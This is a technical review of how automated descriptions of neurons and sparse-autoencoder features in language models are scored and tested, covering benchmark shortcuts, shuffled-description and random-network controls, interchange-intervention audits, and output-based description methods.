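Inactive texts usually get more marks than activating texts, because some active tokens fall below the 30% threshold and go unmarked. For example, a feature might be active on 4, 3 and 3 tokens in three texts, with only 2, 1 and 2 of those tokens reaching 30%. The average of 3.3 active tokens is rounded up, so every inactive text gets four marks, while no activating text has more than two. Answering "no" to every text with four marks would then always be correct.

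Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored tests of 500 sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and inactive texts, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally did the scoring. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the scoring code.

The counting rule has an advantage because Chen gave it the value of n. Another rule works without n by answering "yes" whenever a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the test. On 500 new features, this rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of Gemma features, the comparison was inconclusive.

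The language models probably weren't counting marks themselves. Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks followed the same pattern in both kinds of text. The counting rule fell to 0.499, which is chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy changed by only 0.001. So this clue did not inflate the original score, at least for this scorer, though the score alone could not have shown that.

Simulation tests built from the same stored texts contain a different clue, the token's position. Most of these texts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that predicts activation only on the middle token has an average correlation of 0.732.

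A simulator trained on such texts can learn their structure instead of learning to use descriptions. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% of that score. Chen did not test the simulator that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned, but a version trained without descriptions would be a useful comparison for any trained simulator.

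### The order of texts in OpenAI's neuron data

The results on counting marks and middle tokens concern only features. For neurons, Chen used 400 from OpenAI's release for GPT-2 XL. Each neuron's file lists the five most activating texts first, followed by the other texts. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for all other tokens had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. The rule did better on 287 of the 400 neurons.

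GPT-4 did not see this order, so it couldn't have used the same shortcut. The comparison instead shows how high a score one can get by recognising the top texts, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. Suppose two texts have four tokens each, with activations of 8, 0, 4, 0 in the first and 0, 0, 0, 0 in the second. Predicting 1 for every token in the first text and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.54.

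Chen splits the correlation into a part within texts and a part between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' real and predicted averages, weighted by length. The share of the variance in real activations that lies between texts is η², and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the example, the predictions are constant within each text, so the first term is zero and the whole correlation of 0.54 comes from the second term, where η̂ and r_b are both 1.

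A prediction that is constant within each text can score at most η. For the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, higher than GPT-4's score, so that score alone doesn't show that GPT-4 could pick out the right tokens. Recognising the top texts still has some value, because a good description of a snow neuron should point to texts about snow, but it is a coarser skill than picking out the right tokens within them.

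### Shuffled descriptions

The most direct way to check whether a score depends on the description is to give each unit a description written for another unit. PRISM used a control of this kind. Scores should fall sharply after the swap if the scorer uses the description, and stay about the same if it relies on clues in the test.

Chen tried this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. On the 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Jev's training data are not public and could include OpenAI's release.

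Chen also built a cleaner test for 49 of the GPT-2 small features. It used 64-token passages of ordinary web text, cut at random positions so that the strongest activation could be anywhere. For most features, five passages contained an activation and five were random. The middle-token rule scored only 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both models were therefore using the descriptions. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of the 0.331) came from differences within passages, which means it came from finding the right tokens.

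These levels also depend on text length. When Chen cut the same activating passages to different lengths, Jev scored about 0.08 higher with 17 tokens than with 64. Centring the strongest activation made almost no difference. Scores from projects that use different text lengths are therefore not comparable.

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best rule that ignores descriptions and the score with shuffled descriptions does not. This standard may be too strict. Jev fails it on the 400 neurons, scoring 0.197 against the file-order rule's 0.227, but shuffling the descriptions removed over 90% of Jev's score, which shows that Jev used them. Comparing a score with a description-free rule is still useful for judging its size, since a fuzzing accuracy of 0.84 is less impressive when counting marks gives 0.97.

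Chen does not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. For the 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on ordinary text and 0.51 with the middle-token rule's scores. This did not meet the criterion for harm that Chen set in advance. But the test may not be sensitive enough to detect harm. When Chen added a clue to half of the features, the test failed to detect it in all 200 trials.

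In a separate check, Chen rescored two Gemma 2 9B autoencoders whose published fuzzing scores differed by 0.03. Removing the clues in the marks changed that difference by only 0.004.

### Random networks and random features

A score can depend on the description and still provide little information about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

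In many settings, features from trained and random networks had similar scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in larger ones. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because a given word enters it in the same form each time. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature is active on "papers", whether the text is about sandpaper, essays or a vehicle's documents. "The word 'papers'" correctly describes when this feature is active, so a high score would be correct even though the network has not learned anything about papers.

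To measure how far features go beyond single words, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained network also had features with both high entropy and high scores, which the authors take as a sign of more complex concepts.

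In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which responds to an early version of the paper, one commenter argues that the similar scores are unsurprising because features for single words are the easiest to describe. The commenter cites a 2023 check in which Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer network with random weights. Bricken and colleagues found features for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", but could not make much sense of the others. Another commenter blames the evaluation method and expects features from real language models to be much better. Heap and colleagues largely agree, since they accept that sparse autoencoders may learn something from trained models and claim only that average scores fail to show it.

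In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder contains the features' directions. In one baseline, each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In another, the encoder's weights stay random and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

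Descriptions averaged 0.88 accuracy with restricted directions (0.87 in the paper's summary) and 0.90 with a fully trained autoencoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 (chance would be 0.5).

The random encoder's result is more relevant for judging descriptions, because a description score depends only on when a feature is active, and the baseline with restricted directions can still learn that freely. Its directions can also change more than a similarity of 0.8 suggests. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline's high score therefore doesn't show that random features are as easy to describe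 as learned ones.

The comparison of descriptions also comes from a single run. Korznikov and colleagues repeated two other measures three times, and on those the trained autoencoders were significantly better in about two thirds of comparisons. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Both studies concern sparse-autoencoder features, so they don't show how descriptions of neurons in a random network would score. The closest evidence about neurons is La Rosa and colleagues' finding that untrained image networks produce generic formulas about colours.

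Researchers can compare units instead of descriptions by leaving the description out. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* and *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) both do this.

### Checks to run

One check is to **shuffle the descriptions** and score every unit again on the same texts, using another unit's description. The result should be close to chance. Chen's evidence for this control covers both neurons and features. Random swaps are an easy test because a scorer needs only a rough idea of the topic to tell snow from tax law. Swapping descriptions between similar units is a harder test, much like the one McCann proposed.

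A useful check is to try rules that ignore the description and report the best rule's score next to the real one. These rules can use the number of marks, the position of a token, or the order of the texts, and they require no calls to a language model. It is better still to remove these clues by cutting texts at random positions and marking inactive texts in the same pattern as activating ones. For simulation, Chen also recommends reporting the part of the score that comes from within texts.

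**Repeat the draw.** *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends scoring the same units on several random draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. Averaging over draws can help. If a single draw has an ICC of ρ, the average of k independent draws has an ICC of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Reaching 0.5 would take two draws for fuzzing and five for detection on Pythia-160M, and six and 14 on Apertus-8B. For simulation and purity, the estimates were at or below zero, so averaging a few more draws is unlikely to help. These numbers come from sparse-autoencoder features. Neurons are often active on many more tokens, so they need to be measured separately.

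**Scoring the original description on a second corpus** can show whether its score depends on the corpus. The change between draws from the first corpus gives a baseline for comparison. If the score falls by much more than that, a new description written from the second corpus may name a concept that the first one missed. The 2026 audit tested changes of corpus only on features, but the earlier work on BERT showed that the same problem affects neurons.

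## Testing high-scoring descriptions by prediction and by intervention

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is correct, even when the score depends on the description. In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited OpenAI's GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons with two tests. The first checks whether a description predicts when its neuron is active. The second uses a task that depends on a concept and checks whether the model uses the neurons described as representing that concept.

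### Predicting when a neuron is active

Huang and colleagues treat a description as a set of strings and count it as correct if the neuron has a positive activation on every string in the set and on no others. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000" and "2001", but also "the year before 2002" and countless other phrases, so they test a sample.

They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they collected two kinds of test sentence:

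- **Sentences that fit the description.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the description covers and wrote a sentence around each. Precision falls if the neuron is inactive on them.
- **Sentences that activate the neuron.** The team searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covers them. Recall falls if it doesn't.

The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. The neurons were therefore inactive on about a third of the phrases their descriptions covered, and the descriptions missed half of the strings that activated the neurons. The descriptions were still informative, because descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00.

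Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so a score of 0.95 didn't indicate a more accurate description than a score of 0.82. Because the sample included only neurons with scores between 0.8 and 1, the simulation score could still be informative over its full range.

The test is strict in counting any activation above zero, even though GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from each neuron's strongest activations. Recall also depends on the mix of test sentences, so it may differ from the share of a neuron's activity that the description covers in ordinary text.

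Weak activations don't easily explain some of the errors. One neuron, described as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to words for big or major changes. Another, described as responding to days of the week, was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on".

In most of the recall errors, the neuron was active on a coherent concept unrelated to its description. This would be expected if the neurons are polysemantic and each description covers only one of its neuron's concepts.

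### How a half-wrong description gets a high score

A poor description can pass the 0.8 mark, as in the earlier example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", an even chance of finding one requires about 6,900 random texts, and the simulation score uses only five.

Even if a text with "2001" did appear, the score would hardly fall. Suppose the test uses ten texts of 64 tokens. Each of the five top texts contains "2000" once, and one of the random texts contains "2001" once. The simulator predicts an activation of 10 on all six years, but the neuron is active only on the five occurrences of "2000", which still gives a correlation of 0.91.

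In the audit, half of the sentences written from this description would contain "2001", so its precision would be 0.5. Its recall would be 1 and its F1 0.67. Because the audit gives rare strings more weight than they have in ordinary text, it is a poor estimate of how often the description would mislead someone reading typical web pages, but a better test of whether the description is true.

### Groups of neurons

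Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons with similar descriptions. They trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the group's activations, to detect the concept. The F1 scores were:

| Neurons in the group | Similar descriptions | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The descriptions hardly helped in choosing groups of 16 neurons. Huang and colleagues suggest that the smaller groups already included most of the relevant neurons. Alternatively, information about a concept may be spread so widely that a trained probe can find it in almost any group. If so, a neuron's usefulness for predicting a concept is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron.

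### Swapping activations between inputs

To test whether the model uses a neuron, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. Their example is the prompt "The year after Y is", which a model should complete with the year Y + 1:

1. Run the model on a source input, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
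2. Run the model on a base input, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. See which year the model predicts.

If the neuron carries the year to the output, the swap should change the model's prediction from 2024 to 2001, which is what it would predict for the source input. If the model still predicts 2024, the swap had no effect on the answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the model gives the source input's answer after the swap. The same test works for a group of neurons if one swaps all their activations together. The model has to solve the task perfectly without intervention, so that a failure reflects the choice of neurons and not the model's ability.

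This method has the advantage that the neuron takes each replacement value on some input, whereas setting an activation to zero may produce a value it rarely has. The combination of values can still be unusual, because the rest of the network is processing a different year. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the related point that even a well-controlled effect of editing a feature supports only a claim about the edit, and that explaining the model's normal computation takes further evidence.

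### Which neurons changed the output

The audit covered six concepts, with two tasks for each. About 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions, or 27%, mention one of these concepts:

| Concept | Share of descriptions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; compare two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb in the past tense; continue a list of sentences with or without objects |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
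| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; name the office someone held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose a verb's tense; give the next day |
| Plural endings | 0.1% | Match a verb to a noun; match a pronoun to a noun |

For each task, the team made 256 pairs of inputs and swapped the activations of between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer or a range of layers. They chose the neurons at random, by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept, or by activation. The activation method picked neurons that were highly active on the concept's tokens and less active on other tokens.

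Editing neurons chosen by activation worked far better than editing neurons chosen by description or at random. On most tasks, choosing by description worked about as well as choosing at random. On numbers, it did better than random choice but still far worse than choosing by activation.

Swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the swap transfers everything that layer computed from the source word. More informatively, the 20% of first-layer neurons whose activity best matched the concept produced 80% of the effect, though that is still 1,280 neurons. In middle and later layers, the team saw effects only when they swapped neurons in several consecutive layers at once. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

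The comparison somewhat favors activations over descriptions, because the team chose the activation-based group using activations on the test inputs themselves. Descriptions of rare concepts are also scarce. Only 0.1% of descriptions mention plural endings, or about six neurons in an average layer, so most neurons in a group of 64 (1% of the layer) would have no relevant description. This may partly explain why descriptions did best for numbers, the most common concept. But it can't explain the whole result, because descriptions of verbs are also common and did no better than random.

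Polysemanticity may be another reason for the gap. A neuron that responds most strongly to legal terms and less strongly to numbers will probably have a description about law. A search for neurons that respond to numbers would miss this neuron if it selected by description, but could find it if it selected by activation.

The two parts of the audit also cover different neurons. The prediction test used only descriptions that scored at least 0.8, of which there are about 1,700. The intervention test used 80,000 descriptions, so at least 97% of them must have scored lower. It used the best-scoring descriptions first, so its smallest groups are the most relevant to high-scoring descriptions, but even these groups probably included many descriptions with low scores.

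### What a failed swap can mean

A neuron may contribute to the answer even if swapping it alone has no effect. Suppose five neurons each add one vote for the year they detect, and the model predicts the year with the most votes. If all five detect 2024, swapping one so that it votes for 2001 still leaves four votes for 2024, and the prediction stays the same. Each neuron therefore has an accuracy of 0 when tested alone, although the model uses all five. Swapping any three would change the answer to 2001.

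Some real neurons behave in a similar way. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They set the other neurons in the same six layers to zero, except for four that are among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. They then used KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes, to measure how far the model's next-word probabilities moved from the original ones. The divergence was 0.06 to 0.07 when they removed any one of the six neurons, and 4.56 when they removed all six.

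However, redundancy varies between groups. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A single neuron can therefore be critical, although Huang and colleagues found no such neurons in GPT-2 XL.

A concept can also be distributed, so that only a combination of activations identifies it. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods for locating the variables that a model uses in a task and found that sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) reported a similar result using interchange interventions on a city's country and continent. Replacing neurons with learned features is therefore not enough to solve the problem. The best method in *MIB* was distributed alignment search, which learns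 directions by training on interchange interventions. This gives it an advantage, because it is trained for the kind of success that the test measures.

The task may also be a poor test of the description. A neuron described as responding to "years" might have the same activation on every year. Swapping its activation between 2000 and 2023 would then change nothing, even if the model uses the neuron to recognise that a year is present. Testing that role would require swapping activations between a year and something else, such as "college". Huang and colleagues' definition allows such pairs, but in their experiments they filled each template only with examples of the concept. The neurons therefore had to encode which number or place was in the text, although many were described only as detecting numbers or places.

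This objection weakens the conclusion that the descriptions are causally wrong, but it doesn't explain why neurons chosen by activation did so much better on the same pairs. Correlation can therefore help locate groups of neurons that the model uses, even when descriptions of individual neurons do not.

Methods that estimate each neuron's effect on the output can find much smaller groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues selected neurons this way for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the other neurons were held at their average activations. The audit used a different model and test, so the group sizes aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests that the large groups in GPT-2 XL partly reflect how the audit team selected neurons.

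### Descriptions that are too vague to test

Huang and colleagues also question whether ordinary language is suitable for describing neurons. One of GPT-4's descriptions, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", could mean that the neuron responds to all sentence endings, but mostly to full stops, or that it responds only to full stops. Suppose the neuron is active only on full stops, and a test has ten sentences ending in a full stop and ten ending in a question mark or exclamation mark. The description's precision is then 0.5 under the broad reading and 1 under the narrow one.

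More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which causes the same problem. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could include pizza toppings, all Italian food or both, and the method offers no way to have GPT-4 clarify the description. Although the team removed ambiguous sentences from the test, the audit's results still depend on how GPT-3.5 interpreted such phrases.

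Vagueness explains only some of the errors. Descriptions based on a word's form, such as its spelling, are usually easier to check, but their precision was only 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other descriptions.

Huang and colleagues argue against having the explainer use a restricted form of English with fixed meanings, because readers would need training to understand it, which removes the main advantage of ordinary language. They suggest an existing formal language instead, such as a programming language.

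*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a small language for describing sparse-autoencoder features. The language has separate terms for an exact string, all forms of a word, and a category such as colours. A description can join these terms in sequence, list them as alternatives, or limit them to a context such as politics. For example, a feature can be described as responding to a time followed by "p.m.", which is less ambiguous than "references to time".

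These descriptions scored about as well as ordinary ones and were more consistent. When the explainer was given different samples of the same feature's activating texts, it produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that use ordinary language.

In one study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of features and wrote phrases that should or should not activate each feature. They did as well or better with the formal descriptions for 9 of 12 features. Most understood the formal language after a short explanation and one example, so the need for training may be a smaller obstacle than Huang and colleagues expected.

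A formal language still leaves some vagueness, because someone has to decide what belongs to a category, and the category can be wrong. One feature responds to the names of famous musicians, but its description, "musician", wrongly suggests that it would also respond strongly to "guitarist". The language can list alternatives for a feature with two clear concepts, but Boggust and colleagues found that descriptions of highly polysemantic features often became incoherent. Logical formulas for image neurons are similarly limited, because they have exact meanings but usually fit the neurons poorly.

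### Newer models and better descriptions

Later studies have tested parts of the audit's conclusions on newer models with different methods. *FADE* (2025) scored descriptions on four measures, including one for the feature's causal role. It found that methods relying on a single measure, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions, which supports the audit's criticism of the simulation score.

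More recent results for neurons are more favourable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is much easier than the audit's, because random texts seldom reveal that a description is too broad.

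Their other test is closer to a causal test. They removed a neuron's activations, which damaged the model's predictions, then replaced them with activations simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions captured much of the activity that matters to the output. The test doesn't show that the model uses the neuron to represent the described concept, because accurate activations would repair the damage whatever the neuron's role.

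Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If GPT-2 XL behaves similarly, the audit's rule of counting every activation above zero gives too much weight to activity that hardly affects the output.

Another approach is to find the neurons by intervention first and describe them afterwards. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of neurons that often influence the same predictions, tested each group by removing it or keeping only that group, and then had a language model describe what it does. For 10.3% of new prompts, they found a group of at most 128 neurons that could account for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. This shows that the groups matter to the output, but the descriptions could still be wrong, and Shilov and colleagues cite the 2023 audit as a reason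 to be cautious about theirs.

A description can also be accurate about a neuron's inputs but a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to say "John", both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the John credited with writing the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, from the set by Choi and colleagues, covers when the neuron is active but doesn't mention "John". Someone searching the descriptions for neurons that help the model produce this name would miss it.

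## Describing and testing a neuron's effect on the model's output

A description can correctly identify every input that activates a neuron without explaining the neuron's role. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

Raising the neuron's activation in the middle of a sentence could distinguish the two roles. If the neuron signals a capital letter, capitalised words should become more likely as the next token. If it counts sentences, the prediction for the next token should hardly change, but the model might later overestimate how many sentences the text contains.

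### Putting simulated activations into the model

Bills and colleagues designed an ablation score that measures whether errors in a description matter to the model's output. The simulator first predicts the neuron's activations from the description. The subject model then processes each text three times:

1. with the neuron's real activations
2. with the simulated activations in their place
3. with the neuron's mean activation in their place on every token

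The score, as Atkinson and Feucht give it, is

ablation score = 1 − (average JSD between runs 2 and 1) / (average JSD between runs 3 and 1)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities in the two runs. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 bit if no token has a nonzero probability in both runs. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, 0 if they change it as much as the mean does, and negative if they change it more.

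Suppose the model normally gives a 90% probability to a capitalised word after a full stop. The probability falls to 80% with the simulated activations and 50% with the mean. If we count only two outcomes, capitalised or not, the divergences from the normal output are 0.014 and 0.147 bits. The score is 1 − 0.014/0.147, or about 0.90.

The ablation score can rank descriptions differently from the correlation score. Take the earlier neuron for snow and dogs, and suppose that using its mean changes the output by 0.02 bits after "snow", 0.08 bits after "dog" and nothing elsewhere. The neuron is rarely active, so its mean is close to 0, and leaving out a concept does about as much damage as using the mean. If the simulator otherwise predicts the right strengths, the scores are:

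| Description | Change after "snow" | Change after "dog" | Ablation score | Correlation, from the earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| dogs | 0.02 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| snow and dogs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |

"Snow" has the higher correlation because snow activates the neuron more strongly, but "dogs" has the higher ablation score because the neuron's activation on dogs affects the output more.

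Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation because the ablation score, which requires running the subject model again for every new description, took a lot of computation. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team found the correlation "a reasonable proxy" for the ablation score, but give no figure for how closely the two agreed. Even if they agreed well on average, reversals like the one in the table could still occur for particular neurons.

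Unlike the correlation, the ablation score also requires converting predictions into the neuron's own units. Bills and colleagues used the correlation between predicted and real activations to calculate the conversion. When Oikarinen and Weng adapted the score for their weighted sums, they optimised the conversion instead, which gave noticeably higher scores but took more computation. Ablation scores from different projects may therefore differ even if the descriptions are equally good.

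Like the similar test by Tigges and colleagues, the ablation score doesn't show what the neuron does, even when it is perfect.

### Descriptions based on the output

An explainer needs evidence from the model's output to describe a neuron's effect on it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) proposes two ways to get this evidence.

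The first, VocabProj, uses the model's weights. When a neuron in a feed-forward block is active, it adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. VocabProj treats v as if it were the model's final state and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the final state into token scores. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Computing the scores takes a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores what later layers do with v. As one would expect, VocabProj worked worse in early layers, where more computation follows.

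The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts, first normally and then with the unit's activation fixed at a high value. It averages the change in each token's score, and the explainer describes the tokens that changed most. Unlike VocabProj, this method includes the effects of later layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues evaluated the descriptions with two tests:

- **Input test.** Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation.
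- **Steering test.** The subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the unit's activation raised to four different levels. It does the same for two randomly chosen units. GPT-4o mini reads the three sets of texts and picks the one that fits the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

For 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the results of the input test were:

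| Evidence given to the explainer | Descriptions that passed |
|---|---|
| Top texts | 85.6% |
| Top texts, keeping the best of several descriptions | 89.8% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% |
| VocabProj and TokenChange | 72.4% |
| Top texts and TokenChange | 87.2% |
| All three | 86.2% |

The test is lenient, because even a useless description would pass about half the time for a neuron whose activation varies continuously. Adding output evidence to the top texts made little difference on this test, and the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, which use only top texts, did best.

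The order of the methods reversed in the steering test. For sparse-autoencoder features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, 49.2% of descriptions based on top texts passed, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. Combining input and output evidence raised the results for Gemma by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single method on both tests. Units in feed-forward blocks, including neurons, were harder to describe by their effects, with best results of about 45% to 50%, against about 66% for features in the residual stream.

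TokenChange has an advantage in the steering test because it collects its evidence the way the test does, by raising the unit's activation. VocabProj doesn't have this advantage and did about as well, so similarity to the test doesn't fully explain the gain over top texts. However, an incomplete description can easily pass the test. If raising a neuron's activation promotes words about both snow and dogs, a judge given only "snow" could still pick the right texts, because two random units would seldom promote either.

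Input and output descriptions can complement each other. One feature is active on sentences about business and finance but promotes the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description for 100 features and judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs may be more common among features in general.

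Output descriptions can also suggest activating inputs that a corpus lacks. The team took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that VocabProj and TokenChange produced. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in feed-forward blocks. Most of the features that became active needed only a single token after the start-of-text marker. An isolated token is an unusual input, however, and may not show what the features do in ordinary text.

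Both methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may not work for a unit that tracks something like position in a text. The team also gave the explainer the tokens a neuron promotes and the tokens it suppresses, but didn't evaluate the two sets separately. The description "capital letters" might therefore fit a neuron that makes capitals less likely.

### Scoring the effect of an intervention

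Paulo and colleagues score a description by how much easier it is to guess after reading text that the model wrote under intervention. The subject model continues each prompt once normally and once with the feature's activation changed. A scorer model then estimates the probability of the description z given each text:

S = average of [log p(z | text with intervention) − log p(z | normal text)]

If the scorer gives the description a probability of 2% after the normal text and 8% after the changed text, the score for that prompt is ln(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39. A score of 0 means the intervention made the description no easier to guess.

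A strong enough intervention can make any feature look easy to describe, for example by making the model repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by the average KL divergence from the model's normal output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues control strength the same way, and He and colleagues reused their steering test for SAEExplainer.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. This effect takes one phrase to describe, but no simple description fits the feature's inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. The feature is active where words about reputation are likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of text. To predict its activation from the text, a description would have to capture much of the model's reasoning about what comes next.

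Across features in this layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. This suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them, and that a low fuzzing score is not a good reason to discard a feature. The correlation doesn't show that accurate input descriptions predict effects badly, because the intervention scores applied to separate descriptions written from the features' effects.

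Two controls support the score. Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than features from a randomly initialised one, especially under stronger interventions, and the real descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

### Asking a model what it sees in a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, steered visual features in models that read images. They gave each model a plain white image, added one sparse-autoencoder feature's direction at every position in the vision encoder, which processes the image, and prompted the language part to describe the image. If the feature represents branches, the model should describe branches even though the image is blank.

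They compared this with showing the model the five images that activate the feature most. A hybrid method used the same five images and also steered the feature while the model looked at them. The table gives two of their measures. AUC compares images generated from the description with random images, and the other measure is the average activation on the generated images. For the methods that use top images, the figures come from images in which everything outside the active regions was hidden:

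| Method | Gemma 3, AUC | Gemma 3, activation | InternVL3, AUC | InternVL3, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.655 | 0.141 |
| Top images | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.768 | 0.187 |
| Top images with steering | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.823 | 0.254 |

Steering alone did worse than top images, but combining the two gave the best results. All three methods had similar IoU between the described region and the feature's active region (0.211 to 0.216 for Gemma 3). Steering with random directions of the same length did much worse, so the descriptions depend on the feature. The descriptions also improved with larger language models, across sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

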